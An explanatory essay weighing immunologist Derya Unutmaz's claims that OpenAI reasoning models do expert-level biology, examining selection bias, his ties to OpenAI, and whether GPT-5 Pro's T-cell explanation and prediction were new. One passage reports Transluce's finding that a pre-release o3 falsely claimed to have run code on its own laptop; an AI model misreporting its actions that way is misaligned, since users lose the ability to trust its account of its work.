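# Skeptical responses to Derya Unutmaz's claims of expert-level AI science

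## What Derya Unutmaz has claimed for AI models

Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at The Jackson Laboratory, a biomedical research institute in the United States, has argued publicly since the autumn of 2024 that AI language models already do parts of biology as well as experts do. He mostly discusses models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and draws mostly on his own work. Typically he gives a model a problem from his laboratory, reads the answer, and reports that it matched or went beyond what he and his colleagues had come up with. Skeptics reply that these are single cases, that he chose and judged them himself, and that he was an enthusiast before he began. Whether they are right depends partly on which of his claims is at issue, since some are much harder to establish than others.

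Unutmaz trained as a physician and has done research for about 35 years. He studies human T cells, white blood cells that kill infected or cancerous cells and help direct the rest of the immune response. According to The Jackson Laboratory's *The Unutmaz Lab*, his group studies how these cells develop, activate and are regulated, and how HIV infection disrupts them.

Unutmaz was interested in AI before he began using it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Frontier Models for Frontier Science with Prof. Derya Unutmaz*, a February 2025 podcast interview he gave as the holder of a ChatGPT Pro grant, he traced that interest to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he read in the early 1990s. About twenty years ago he started a blog called Biosingularity, based on the idea that AI would let biologists treat every disease and, by 2045, reverse ageing. He now gives talks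 on that theme, and Omega Institute's *Derya Unutmaz* introduced him as a leader in joining AI to ageing research for a longevity summit in May 2026. He therefore judges AI answers about T cells as someone who knows the subject about as well as anyone, but who has also expected this kind of progress from AI since the 1990s.

### Reasoning models

Nearly all of his claims concern reasoning models, which generate a long stretch of working, most of it hidden from the user, before they reply. An ordinary chat model starts its reply as soon as it receives a question. OpenAI writes that its "o-series" models learn through training to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". In the case that Unutmaz has documented best, GPT-5 Pro ran for 17 minutes before it answered.

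The relevant models are o1-preview (September 2024), o1-pro (December 2024), o3 (April 2025) and GPT-5 Pro (August 2025), along with OpenAI's Deep Research tool (early 2025). Deep Research uses a reasoning model to search the web and write a report.

Unutmaz puts the dividing line at o1-preview. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the older GPT-4 had helped him keep up with the literature, but that this was "mostly knowledge based" and he had not seen particular insights or innovative ideas from it.

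### The claims in order of date

Unutmaz, who posts on X as DeryaTR_, greeted o1-preview by writing that he had not felt so intellectually stimulated in a long time. He was designing experiments with the model and "asking it to virtually run them". In the prompt he shared, he first told the model that it had now completed all the experiments it had proposed. No real experiments were run. The output was a prediction of what would have happened, and he offered it to his followers as a way of thinking a problem through.

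Then came o1-pro, whose ideas for cancer immunotherapy left him, he wrote in December 2024, "in awe".

By the February 2025 interview, Unutmaz was treating the models as a collaborator "almost on my level", no longer a student but "another professor who is very knowledgeable in the field". He said, "I don't trust any of my own knowledge or ideas without asking AI". He called the idea that AI could not produce anything novel "total nonsense" and thought it would very soon be more creative than people.

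OpenAI was describing its products in similar terms. When it released o3 that April, it wrote in *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* that early testers had praised the model's "ability to generate and critically evaluate novel hypotheses", particularly in biology, mathematics and engineering. This was the company's report of its testers' impressions and should not be attributed to Unutmaz.

Unutmaz made his most detailed claim in November 2025, in the immunology section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). The paper collects short case studies from mathematics, physics and biology, and Unutmaz was one of its fourteen authors. He asked GPT-5 Pro to propose a mechanism for his laboratory's results on T cells and a glucose look-alike, which his group had struggled to explain. He concluded that the model could serve as a "true mechanistic co-investigator",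 "compressing months of reasoning into minutes". He also asked it to predict the result of an experiment that his group had run but not published, and he called the answer "nearly perfect". He wrote that the model's contribution was large enough to "warrant its inclusion as a co-author" of the eventual study.

Co-authorship is a judgment about what someone contributed to one piece of work. A graduate student can earn it by running the decisive assay, so calling a model a co-author does not by itself place it at any particular level of expertise.

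Unutmaz made broader claims in OpenAI's June 2026 feature article, *How GPT‑5 helped immunologist Derya Unutmaz solve a 3-year-old mystery*. He said that doing science without AI would now be like losing both hands, "or half of your brain". He described the successful prediction as the moment he felt that "these models have now come to a point where they really, truly understand". He also said that AI is unlike anything that came before it, including the internet and the industrial revolution.

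The feature dates his "aha" moment to late 2025, but on the podcast he placed his first "eureka moment" more than a year earlier, with o1-preview. He wondered aloud whether that moment had been an early sign of artificial general intelligence, and said he now had such moments almost daily. He explained this by saying that the models were "ten times better" than three or four months before and would be ten times better again in another three or four. He may be right about that, but if he has a new revelation with each model, the strength of his language is little help in judging how good any one of them is.

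In the second half of 2026, Unutmaz turned to software. OpenAI (2026) advertised a recorded conversation with him on 6 July about building tools for biology with Codex, its coding agent. The advertised segments covered analysing cells, simulating immune cells, and a future in which AI helps scientists simulate experiments.

### Four things "expert-level" could mean

None of these phrases specifies a task or a way to measure performance on it. "Expert-level" is testable only when someone claims that a model performs a stated task as well as qualified specialists do, by a stated measure. Unutmaz's statements conflate at least four tasks: recalling and combining what the literature contains, interpreting data, proposing hypotheses that are both new and correct, and predicting the results of experiments. A model could be excellent at one of these tasks and poor at another.

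Unutmaz is emphatic about AI models' ability to work with the scientific literature, and this is the easiest of his claims to accept. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had uploaded his own review article, on a topic where he ranks himself among the best five or ten people in the world, and that o1-pro and Deep Research "found profound things that I missed". He had also used Deep Research to draft a patent application for a colleague, including the search of earlier patents. The work took half an hour, and he estimated that lawyers would have charged $10,000 or more. He called it the best patent application ever, though a patent examiner would be better placed to judge. By June 2026 he was using newer tools to compile cancer mutation data and to draft a textbook on T cells.

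The literature claim has firmer support from outside biology. In the same collection of case studies, the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten problems that an online database of Paul Erdős's questions still listed as unsolved. Anyone can look up those references. But finding the right paper is a different skill from judging how far to believe it, and that judgment matters a great deal in experimental biology.

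His claim about interpreting data is nearly as strong, but what he gave the models varied. In the podcast, he described giving them short summaries. His group first ran the statistics, then told the model that about 500 genes were more active in one condition and another 500 were less active, and asked what mechanism could explain this and which gene would make the best drug target. One such exercise compared a type of T cell in young and old people. Deep Research produced the hypothesis that the young-looking cells in elderly people were no longer young, so the cells had changed in quality as well as number. Unutmaz got emotional reading it. He said it summed up thirty years of his work in one sentence and was an insight he should have had.

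A sentence that captures thirty years of Unutmaz's work may be good synthesis, but by his own description it largely states what that work already implied. The November 2025 task was harder because GPT-5 Pro had to interpret a figure from flow cytometry, a technique that counts cells by their fluorescent labels. Unutmaz wrote that the model "perfectly analyzed the data".

A good hypothesis must be both new and true, and Unutmaz describes the model's hypothesis in stronger terms than his evidence supports. The mechanism GPT-5 Pro proposed had not occurred to his group "despite our deep expertise in this field", and in 2026 he said that it "retrospectively, makes perfect sense". But an idea that is new to one laboratory may be known elsewhere, and many plausible ideas in immunology fail when tested. Bubeck and colleagues placed his case in a chapter on the independent rediscovery of known results,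 not in their chapter on new ones. He has made bolder claims with less evidence. In the podcast he said that o1-pro had found new drug targets for Parkinson's disease for a friend, and that "this is going to go into clinical trials". He named neither the targets nor the trial, so outsiders cannot follow up the claim.

His position on predicting experiments has changed the most. In 2024 he was asking o1-preview to run experiments virtually, yet in February 2025 he conceded that complex experiments could not yet happen inside a computer, "because the AI doesn't have that much of a predictive power". The "nearly perfect" prediction followed nine months later. OpenAI reports that by June 2026 he was routinely using GPT-5 Pro to simulate experiments and decide which ones to run in the laboratory, and that this could save weeks, months or even years of work. Of the four claims, the one about prediction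 would be the most valuable if true, because experiments are the slow and expensive part of biology. It is also the claim that a single success supports least, because a researcher who drops experiments on a model's advice needs to know how often the model is wrong.

The word "simulate" can mislead here, because GPT-5 Pro wrote a prose prediction of what would happen and why, rather than computing the behaviour of cells from physical or chemical rules. The word may be more literal in Unutmaz's work with Codex, which writes programs.

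### The limits he accepts

Unutmaz does not present the models as infallible. When friends send him medical questions, he consults ChatGPT and then double-checks the answer himself. On The Cognitive Revolution, the interviewer Nathan Labenz pressed him for a hit rate. Unutmaz first said that Deep Research was "100% satisfactory" and that no response from it or the o1 models had been unsatisfactory. He then gave a useful and believable figure for what happens when he asks a model to find the weak points in a research plan. He can dismiss some of what it lists, but one item in two, three or four turns out to be very important. The two answers can both be true if a response is satisfactory whenever it contains something of value. That is a low bar, and on that reading "100%" does not mean that the models were always right.

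Unutmaz also included a caveat in the November 2025 case study. One experiment that GPT-5 Pro recommended was already in a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) from his laboratory, and he acknowledged that the model "may have known about this finding".

Unutmaz has sounded both cautious and absolute about AI in medicine. In the FoundMyFitness podcast clip *How AI Could Reduce Diagnostic Errors*, he describes AI as a potential second set of eyes for clinicians. In the February 2025 interview, he said it had become unethical for medicine not to use AI, and asked why he should trust a human opinion, including his own, "when you have literally professors in your pocket".

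The most important limit on the "expert-level" claim is that an expert still has to judge the output, and OpenAI has stated this more clearly than Unutmaz has. In its June 2026 feature, OpenAI wrote that subject expertise "is still key", because someone without Unutmaz's background could not have told whether the proposed mechanism was important. If so, the model made a real contribution by proposing an explanation, but it did only part of an expert's work, since Unutmaz had to judge whether the explanation was worth having. Unutmaz has sometimes talked as if AI could take over that part too. In the podcast he expected doctorates and medical degrees to be "mostly replaceable within a decade or so", and said he would probably hire a passionate 19-year-old with AI over a 40-year-old with twenty years of experience. He granted that the 19-year-old might be "missing the experience part a bit",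 but thought AI would increasingly fill that gap.

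## Objections about anecdote, selection and conflict of interest

Most of the criticism that names Unutmaz goes back to a single post on X from December 2024 describing what o1-pro had done for his cancer research. His critics objected that nobody could conclude much from the post even if the immunology was right, which they did not dispute.

### Idea #9

Unutmaz was working on immunotherapy, which treats cancer by helping the patient's immune system attack it. His group engineers T cells for this purpose. In solid tumours such as breast cancer, the T cells face an overwhelming number of cancer cells and gradually stop working, which immunologists call exhaustion. To study this, the group combines engineered human T cells with 3D-bioprinted breast cancer tissue.

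Unutmaz asked o1-pro to take printed tumours of this kind as a model and look for ways around exhaustion. His detailed prompt listed possible ingredients, including reprogrammed T cells, synthetic gene circuits, signalling proteins and changes to the cells' metabolism. He asked for pitfalls and alternatives, and restricted the model to experiments on human cells outside the body. He also suggested drawing inspiration from other fields, such as Battle Royale games, in which many players fight in a shrinking arena until one is left. He said he wanted to push the model beyond conventional approaches.

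He had already tried the theme on GPT-4o and o1-preview. He wrote that their ideas were better than those of most PhD students, but that he could have had most of them himself. He found o1-pro far more creative and singled out a proposal he called Idea #9, after its place in the sequence of iterations. In Idea #9, T cells face escalating challenges and must "adapt or fail", as players do in the game. He was "really amazed" by its suggestion that overly short intervals between stimulations might be driving exhaustion in current therapies.

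Two of Unutmaz's reasons for being impressed were that no previous model had addressed how biological events depend on time or produced the idea of "adapt or fail". These comparisons with other models don't show whether an immunologist had already proposed the same thing, which is plausible because prolonged stimulation is the textbook cause of exhaustion. The escalating contest came from the game that Unutmaz had put in the prompt.

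Unutmaz's account of o1-preview has also shifted. In *OpenAI访谈科学家* ("OpenAI interviews a scientist"), Zhang Yaqi reports a 2026 conversation between Unutmaz and Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer relations. Unutmaz recalled that OpenAI had invited him to try o1-preview in September 2024, and that its answer to a Battle Royale prompt about T cells and tumours nearly moved him to tears. But by December 2024 he was describing o1-preview's ideas on this theme as mostly things he could have come up with. Both reactions may well be sincere, because he was first comparing o1-preview with GPT-4o and later with o1-pro.

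### The replies on LessWrong

The post reached LessWrong, a forum whose users have long been interested in AI, in early 2025. Cole Wyeth had argued there that large language models had "never done anything important" and had produced no novel insight in any area of science. Abram Demski, who thought this might be wrong, asked readers for counterexamples. One commenter offered Idea #9, admitting to no relevant expertise but pointing out that Unutmaz's work had nearly 30,000 citations, so he presumably knew what he was talking about.

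One commenter called Unutmaz "an avid OpenAI fan" whom the company trusted enough to make an early tester. The commenter argued that someone known to be overly enthusiastic about AI will give overly enthusiastic impressions, which readers should take "with a pound of salt", but said this was not an accusation of dishonesty.

The other objection would apply to an unenthusiastic scientist too. A critic who also disclaimed expertise in immunology asked whether o1-pro had solved a standing problem and whether its suggestions worked. The critic wanted the idea verified by experiment, or at least by a consensus of professionals outside the project, and worried that models might "propose hundreds of ideas and most of them fail", leaving laboratory time as the bottleneck.

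The second objection is the better one because an experiment could settle it, without any judgment of Unutmaz's character. No one appears to have published a test of Idea #9 since, and Unutmaz does not appear to have answered either commenter.

Wyeth's general claim no longer holds. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, a fifty-year-old mathematics problem, in just under an hour. But a mathematical proof is not evidence that Idea #9 works in a T cell.

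### Critics of AI science in general

Few named scientists have publicly criticised Unutmaz's claims, and no immunologist appears to have done so in print. Several writers who might look like his critics were writing about something else.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, mentioned the cancer post in *o1 Turns Pro* (December 2024). In one line, he said that o1-pro had unlocked great new ideas for Unutmaz and that Unutmaz was "super excited". He added no criticism, though he was willing to discount enthusiasts and introduced another user in the same roundup as "always the most impressed person".

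Mowshowitz was much harsher about the next model in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, but he was criticizing its reliability. He cited tests by Transluce, an AI research group, which ran more than a thousand conversations with a pre-release version of o3. In 71 of them, o3's output included a claim that it had run code on its own laptop, though it had no laptop. This matters to anyone who relies on a model's account of how it reached an answer, but it doesn't rebut anything Unutmaz reported.

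RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) discussed a claim by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that top scientists were getting "legitimately good and useful novel ideas" from o3 and o4-mini. It predicted that experts would struggle to agree on what counts as a discovery by an AI. Idea #9 is a good example of this difficulty because Unutmaz supplied the problem, the ingredients and the analogy, and then chose it as the best idea.

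Such disputes are much easier to settle in mathematics. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), senior OpenAI researchers announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved a set of notoriously difficult problems, when it had only found existing answers. The claim was soon corrected. An immunologist who overrates a hypothesis about T cells is much less likely to be corrected quickly, because somebody has to do the experiment first.

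### The selection argument

The remark about hundreds of failed ideas points to a more general argument. Set out in full, it goes like this:

Premise 1: Unutmaz has asked these models a great many questions and received many ideas in return.

Premise 2: He publishes the ideas that impress him and says little about the rest.

Premise 3: Even a mediocre source of ideas will occasionally produce one that impresses an expert.

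Conclusion: The ideas he publishes would look much the same whether the model was mediocre or excellent.

The first premise is well supported. Unutmaz has said that he doesn't trust any of his own ideas without asking AI, and the label "#9" suggests he made at least eight earlier attempts in that exercise alone.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the third premise. Suppose each idea from a mediocre model independently has a 10% chance of looking brilliant to an expert. The chance that none of nine ideas looks brilliant is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so at least one will look brilliant about 61% of the time.

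Suppose a much better model has a 30% chance of success with each idea. In nine ideas, it will produce at least one that looks brilliant about 96% of the time, compared with 61% for the weaker model. A reader told only that there was at least one therefore has evidence favouring the better model by roughly 1.6 to 1. If Unutmaz had committed to asking for one idea and reporting it whatever it was, a brilliant-looking answer would have favoured the better model by 3 to 1. With fifty ideas, both models would almost always produce a success, so hearing that there was one would be almost no evidence for the better model.

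Ideas from one conversation are not independent. The ninth may have built on the first eight with Unutmaz's guidance, which would make it the product of a collaboration rather than the luckiest of nine attempts. He also didn't say that the other eight were bad. So the arithmetic shows why readers need to know the number of attempts, but it doesn't measure how good o1-pro was.

Unutmaz would presumably dispute the second premise. He told The Cognitive Revolution that every answer had been satisfactory, which would mean he had no failures to leave out, but that is hard to take literally. His estimate of how often a model's criticisms of a research plan prove important is a better reply, because it at least takes into account the criticisms that don't. But he was estimating from memory, and finding flaws in a plan is different from inventing a therapy.

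In the GPT-5 paper by Bubeck and colleagues, two of Unutmaz's co-authors gave readers more information for judging their results than he did. Sébastien Bubeck wrote that his test on a mathematical theorem was his first attempt of this kind and that he had tried no other paper. Alex Lupsasca reported that GPT-5 Pro first answered his question about black holes incorrectly and succeeded only after he had guided it through an easier version. Unutmaz's section describes a series of successes and omits some of the model's output.

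Even if Unutmaz published every conversation, another selection effect would remain. OpenAI chooses its early testers and decides which scientists to feature. A biologist who tried o1-pro for a week and got nothing useful from it has little reason to post about it, and OpenAI has less reason to write about that biologist.

### When one success is enough

The best answer to these objections is that a discovery remains a discovery however many attempts failed. A commenter in Demski's thread gave the good example of FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. Its language model wrote millions of computer programs in search of a large "cap set", a collection of points in which no three lie on a line. A few of the programs produced a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, a new result. The millions of useless programs don't count against it, because a computer can check each candidate with little computation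 and discard the failures.

Readers in the same thread argued about Google's AI co-scientist, which had produced five hypotheses about drug-resistant bacteria. One hypothesis matched an answer the researchers had already reached. One reader thought the other four made the result less impressive, since someone who knows the answer will probably recognise something like it among enough guesses. Another replied that this is not true in general, because a model is unlikely to reach the answer by guessing when a problem is hard to solve but easy to verify.

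That reply is right about cap sets but much weaker for immunology, where checking is the expensive part. According to Zhang, Unutmaz told Huet that 95% to 98% of biology experiments fail. He meant it as a lesson in persistence, and many of those failures may be technical ones that refute nothing. Still, at that failure rate, testing each extra idea takes a laboratory substantial work. Suppose, in another invented case, that a model offers a hundred plausible ideas, one of them right, and that a laboratory can test five a year. If it picks at random, it has a 5% chance of testing the right one in the first year. Almost all the value then lies in choosing well, and it was Unutmaz who chose Idea #9.

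One verified success is enough to show that a model *can* make a discovery, which Wyeth had denied. But "expert-level" describes how well a model usually performs, so its failures matter too.

Some of Unutmaz's later reports meet the demand for verification better than Idea #9 did. In the GPT-5 paper, he compared a prediction about engineered T cells with an experiment his laboratory had already run. In 2026, he told Huet that GPT-5.5 Pro had recently predicted the result of an extremely complex experiment with 100% accuracy, almost as if it had his thirty years of laboratory experience. Predictions like these are better evidence than an idea that merely reads well, because they can turn out wrong. However, he has not said how many predictions he asked for.

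### His ties to OpenAI

The "avid fan" objection conflates Unutmaz's enthusiasm with his connection to OpenAI. OpenAI gave him early access to o1-preview. When it launched its $200-a-month subscription in December 2024, it also announced ten grants to medical researchers at American institutions, and *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* named Unutmaz as a recipient. Bhaskar (2024) reported the programme on 6 December, the same month Unutmaz praised o1-pro for Idea #9.

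OpenAI described these as "grants of ChatGPT Pro", and the announcement mentions no cash. A year's subscription costs $2,400 at list price, a small sum for a research laboratory. Seven of the GPT-5 paper's fourteen authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, while Unutmaz lists only The Jackson Laboratory. OpenAI then made him the subject of its June 2026 feature and interviewed him about Codex.

No public record appears to show OpenAI giving Unutmaz a fee, a salary or shares. He also does not appear to have publicly denied being paid or replied to the charge that he is too close to the company.

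Readers can infer from a tie like this which way a judgment might lean, but not whether it did or by how much. Unutmaz's enthusiasm predates the tie by decades, so a free subscription probably doesn't explain his opinions. More likely, OpenAI sought him out because he already held them. That makes him seem more honest, but it worsens the selection problem, because a company that recruits testers who are inclined to be impressed will get favorable reports.

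Researchers who work for a company can still criticize its products. Bubeck and colleagues, half of them from OpenAI, warn that GPT-5 "can confidently make mistakes" and "ardently defend them", and that small changes in a prompt can make results hard to reproduce. They describe the model's failings more bluntly than Unutmaz usually does.

The tie also matters more for some of his statements than for others. OpenAI dates the glucose experiment behind his best-known case to 2022, before he had any of these models, so the tie can hardly have influenced the measurements. It could have influenced which results he uploaded, which answers he wrote about, and his decision to call one of them "nearly perfect". Other immunologists could check that last judgment by grading the same answers without knowing their source.

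## Whether the T-cell explanation was new and the prediction a real test

Nobody appears to have graded GPT-5 Pro's answers to Unutmaz blind, but anyone can do an easier check on his best-documented case by comparing the model's answers with earlier papers. He credits the model with an explanation that his group had missed and with predicting a result it could not have had access to. His own laboratory had written about the same experiments in 2022, and other immunologists had worked on the question for longer. No critic appears to have published a comparison with these papers.

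### The experiment

T cells break down glucose for energy, through a series of reactions called glycolysis, and use some of it to build the sugar chains that they attach to many of their proteins. Attaching these chains is called N-linked glycosylation. Many receptors need the chains to fold properly and stay on the cell surface.

The drug 2-deoxy-D-glucose, or 2-DG, interferes with both glycolysis and the construction of the sugar chains. It is glucose with one oxygen atom missing. A cell takes it up and starts to process it but cannot finish, which blocks glycolysis. The missing atom is at the one position where glucose differs from mannose, another sugar, so 2-DG mimics mannose as well as glucose. Mannose is a major ingredient of the sugar chains, and 2-DG gets into them and disrupts their construction.

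Unutmaz's group studied how an early shortage of glucose affects what a T cell later becomes. They activated human CD4+ T cells, the "helper" cells that direct other immune cells, and exposed some to 2-DG and others to low glucose. After two days they washed the treatments out and grew the cells for two weeks in IL-2, a growth signal. Then they stimulated the cells again and counted how many made IL-17, the signalling protein typical of inflammatory Th17 cells.

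If 2-DG worked only by starving cells of energy, low glucose should have had a similar effect, but its effect was much smaller. By GPT-5 Pro's reading of the figure, brief exposure to 2-DG produced 13 times as many IL-17-making cells, and 16 to 20 times as many cells carrying two Th17 surface markers.

### GPT-5 Pro's explanation

Unutmaz uploaded the figure with a prompt that named the drug, described the procedure and asked for all potential mechanisms. GPT-5 Pro offered four, which could operate together. The one that impressed him most goes like this:

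1. 2-DG impairs N-linked glycosylation while the T cells are activating.
2. CD25, a part of the receptor for IL-2, needs its sugar chains, so less of it works at the cell surface.
3. The cell therefore responds weakly to IL-2, however much IL-2 surrounds it.
4. IL-2 normally restrains Th17 development, so more cells become or remain Th17 cells.

This explains the puzzle well, because low glucose deprives a cell of fuel without giving it a mannose mimic. The other three candidate explanations were a lasting change in which genes the cells could switch on, better survival of Th17 cells already present at the start, and weaker signalling through the T cell's main receptor. All three are also plausible, and GPT-5 Pro did not rule any of them out.

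It also proposed adding mannose to separate the two effects of 2-DG. The mannose lets the cell build its sugar chains again but leaves glycolysis blocked. If the surplus of Th17 cells then disappears, disrupted glycosylation caused it. Unutmaz's group had already done this experiment, weeks after the original one, and the result matched the model's prediction.

### What the laboratory had already written

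The laboratory posted the mannose result in a preprint on 13 March 2022, with Unutmaz as corresponding author. In *Modulation of glucose metabolism by 2-Deoxy-D-Glucose (2DG) promotes IL-17 producing human T cell subsets*, Chen, Kozhaya and colleagues (2022) reported that mannose reversed the rise in IL-17-producing cells, while the same amount of extra glucose had no effect. Mannose also restored CD25 on naive T cells (those that have not yet met their target) by the fourth day without restoring their glycolysis, which is good evidence that a lack of energy did not cause the fall in CD25.

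Chen and colleagues then suggested that 2-DG might push the cells towards other fuels, such as fatty acids. They also suggested that part of the effect came through N-linked glycosylation, and offered the recovery of CD25 as evidence. They cited a 2015 paper by Chien and colleagues, in which glucosamine, another inhibitor of N-linked glycosylation, reduced CD25 on T cells and promoted Th17 development.

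The preprint contained the first two steps of GPT-5 Pro's explanation and its endpoint. It did not spell out the third step, that weaker IL-2 signalling connects the loss of CD25 to the increase in Th17 cells. An immunologist could easily infer this, since CD25 is part of the IL-2 receptor, and Chien and colleagues had already made the same inference for glucosamine.

Unutmaz's 2025 account is hard to reconcile with this. He wrote that the hypothesis of reduced IL-2 signalling through impaired glycosylation "had not occurred to us previously". That could be true if he meant only the IL-2 step. But he also credited the model with distinguishing a block in glycolysis from a block in glycosylation, which his laboratory had already done in 2022. A reader of the case study would wrongly conclude that glycosylation was a new idea to the group.

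The preprint also proposed glycosylation as a mechanism, but Unutmaz's caveat about what GPT-5 Pro may have known covered only the mannose experiment. There is no need to suspect him of hiding anything, since more than three years had passed, the preprint had six authors, and he told readers that it existed.

OpenAI's feature simplifies the story further. According to OpenAI, the laboratory could not work out what was happening and shelved the experiment until GPT-5 Pro came along; the feature does not mention the preprint. It also gets the mechanism wrong, describing 2-DG as interfering with the construction of IL-2 itself. GPT-5 Pro's explanation concerned the IL-2 receptor, and Chen and colleagues had measured IL-2 secretion and found no difference.

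### The mouse experiments of 2017

Immunologists outside Unutmaz's laboratory had gone further. Araujo and colleagues (2017), in *Glycolysis and glutaminolysis cooperatively control T cell function by limiting metabolite supply*, studied how the branching of N-linked sugar chains affects mouse T cells. Deleting a gene needed for branching sharply reduced CD25 on the cell surface. Blocking branching also produced more Th17 cells. When they increased branching with a sugar supplement, CD25 rose, IL-2 signaling inside the cells recovered, and fewer cells became Th17 cells. This last effect disappeared when they used an antibody to remove IL-2 from the culture.

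They tested 2-DG as well. It reduced branching and promoted Th17 development, and they gave the reason that 2-DG is also a fake mannose.

That is nearly all of GPT-5 Pro's explanation, published more than eight years earlier. However, the researchers used mouse cells and grew them with signals that push T cells towards the Th17 type. They also worked out the IL-2 step by blocking branching in other ways, and did not repeat that part with 2-DG. Unutmaz wrote that he knew of no publication that had tested glycosylation inhibitors or the IL-2 pathway in Th17 cells after 2-DG treatment, and read literally, that can still be true.

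The mouse paper also partly supports Unutmaz, because Chen and colleagues did not cite it and the laboratory may have overlooked the work that came closest to solving its problem. A model that supplies the missing link within 17 minutes is useful whether or not the link is new to science. But this shows only that the model can recall and combine literature, which is the easiest of Unutmaz's claims to accept and fits the decision to put his case in a chapter on rediscovered results.

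### What the model could have known

Leakage, in which a model is given the answer or most of it, could have happened here through the training data, a web search or the prompt.

Other contributors to the same collection took precautions. Bubeck and colleagues describe how Sébastien Bubeck chose a mathematics paper too recent for GPT-5's training data and inspected the model's working to make sure it had not searched the web. Nikita Zhivotovskiy, a researcher at Berkeley, asked about a theorem that was not yet public and reran his questions in a fresh session. Unutmaz reports no such checks, though a search for 2-DG and IL-17 could have found his own preprint, which has both terms in its title.

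The prompt could also have given the model results, in a less obvious way. After the first answer, Unutmaz uploaded the mannose results, and GPT-5 Pro then concluded that impaired glycosylation was the main driver. By then it was interpreting the decisive experiment, which is easier than anticipating it. Unutmaz also lists as a success that the model predicted the effect would occur in memory T cells (survivors of earlier immune responses) and not in naive ones. This may be a similar case, because the answer he printed refers to the pattern as a finding from "your subset sort". The printed text is therefore not a prediction, though the model may have made one earlier, in output that he left out.

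None of this proves that GPT-5 Pro copied anything. It may have reasoned to the right answer from general knowledge of CD25 and 2-DG. But the published exchange is equally compatible with recall, so crediting the model with discovery requires ruling that out.

### What the model may have added

GPT-5 Pro's answer made the IL-2 step explicit, which the preprint had not done, and listed it first. It also proposed experiments the laboratory had not done. One was to block glycosylation with a different drug, tunicamycin, and see whether Th17 cells increased again. Others were to check whether CD25 was missing its sugar chains, to measure the signal that IL-2 triggers inside the cell, and to look for lasting changes around the genes that define Th17 cells. These are sensible tests, and Unutmaz said his group would need to do several of them before publishing.

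GPT-5 Pro also made a weaker suggestion, which was to add extra IL-2. This should counteract the Th17 bias if weak IL-2 signalling caused it. But by GPT-5 Pro's own explanation, the cells lack working receptors, so they might not respond to the extra IL-2 even if the explanation is right. The earlier papers gave reason to expect this. Chen and colleagues had found that added IL-2 did not restore CD25 or normal growth in cells exposed to 2-DG, and Araujo and colleagues had found that extra IL-2 could no longer divert mouse cells from the Th17 type once branching was blocked. GPT-5 Pro also proposed using IL-2 bound to antibodies to force the signal through, which looks like the better experiment.

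It also advised checking that the cells were not MAIT cells, a different type of T cell that shares one of the Th17 markers. That was a good precaution, but part of the laboratory's 2022 preprint was already about how MAIT cells respond to 2-DG.

The explanation remains a well-supported hypothesis for these human cells until somebody does the IL-2 experiments, so OpenAI's headline that GPT-5 helped "solve" the mystery is premature.

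### The cancer-killing prediction

The prediction is better evidence than the explanation because Unutmaz had not published the experimental result. The result therefore seems to have been held out, meaning that the model could not have seen it before predicting it.

The prediction concerned CD8+ T cells, the killer type. Unutmaz first uploaded a figure showing how 2-DG affected PD-1 and LAG-3, two receptors that act as brakes on these cells. Among naive cells, the share carrying both receptors fell from about 94% to 0.8%. He then asked GPT-5 Pro to imagine turning the cells into CAR-T cells, which carry an artificial receptor for a chosen target, in this case CD19, a protein on lymphoma cells. He asked whether earlier treatment with 2-DG would change how well they killed the lymphoma cells.

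GPT-5 Pro predicted that the T cells would kill better, and the laboratory had already found that they did. OpenAI correctly argues that the model could not have got this unpublished result from the internet, but for over a decade the literature had included reasons to expect it.

Sukumar, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Inhibiting glycolytic metabolism enhances CD8+ T cell memory and antitumor function*, found that activating CD8+ T cells in the presence of 2-DG produced more memory cells and improved the T cells' action against tumours. Later reviewers applied the idea to CAR-T cells. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization of metabolism to improve efficacy during CAR-T cell manufacturing*, recommended restraining glycolysis during production and gave 2-DG as an example. A 2023 review, *Targeting of chimeric antigen receptor T cell metabolism to improve therapeutic outcomes*,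 proposed using low levels of 2-DG during manufacture to make the cells more effective. Researchers had also tried the drug on CAR-T cells aimed at CD19 and, according to the review *Metabolic reprogramming of CAR T cells* (2025), the treatment favoured memory cells that multiplied better when they met CD19-bearing tumour cells again.

The prompt also suggested this prediction. GPT-5 Pro had just seen a figure in which 2-DG lowered PD-1 and LAG-3, which restrain killer cells, and the next question was whether those cells would kill more. "Yes" was the natural answer. Unutmaz's summary also counts the fall in PD-1 and LAG-3 among the model's correct predictions, although he had supplied that result. Similar findings had already been published. Chen and colleagues had reported lower PD-1 and LAG-3 in CD4+ cells after 2-DG. A 2023 study, *Low glucose availability potentiates the effects of metformin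 on model T cell activation*, found that 2-DG reduced PD-1 on T cells and attributed the drug's effects mainly to blocked glycosylation.

Still, the outcome was uncertain, because the effect of 2-DG depends heavily on dose and timing. The 2023 CAR-T review describes experiments in which 10 to 50 millimolar of the drug almost abolished killing by CD8+ cells. The 2025 review's group had found that doses up to 0.6 millimolar lowered PD-1 and raised the output of an antitumour signal in already active T cells, while doses above 2.4 millimolar did the opposite. The experiment in Unutmaz's figure used 3 millimolar. His cells got the drug at a different stage, so the results don't conflict, but an immunologist who knew about these dose effects could reasonably have predicted the opposite result.

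Unutmaz does not show the killing data. His only figure from the CD8+ experiments covers PD-1 and LAG-3. GPT-5 Pro predicted that killing would be about the same or slightly lower after 24 hours but higher over 72 hours, especially when there were few T cells for each cancer cell. Unutmaz calls the prediction "nearly perfect" but confirms only that killing increased. Without the data, readers cannot tell whether the 24-hour prediction was right, how large the increase was or how many donors' cells the group tested.

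### How much one correct call is worth

A correct prediction is evidence of understanding only to the extent that a model without understanding would have got it wrong.

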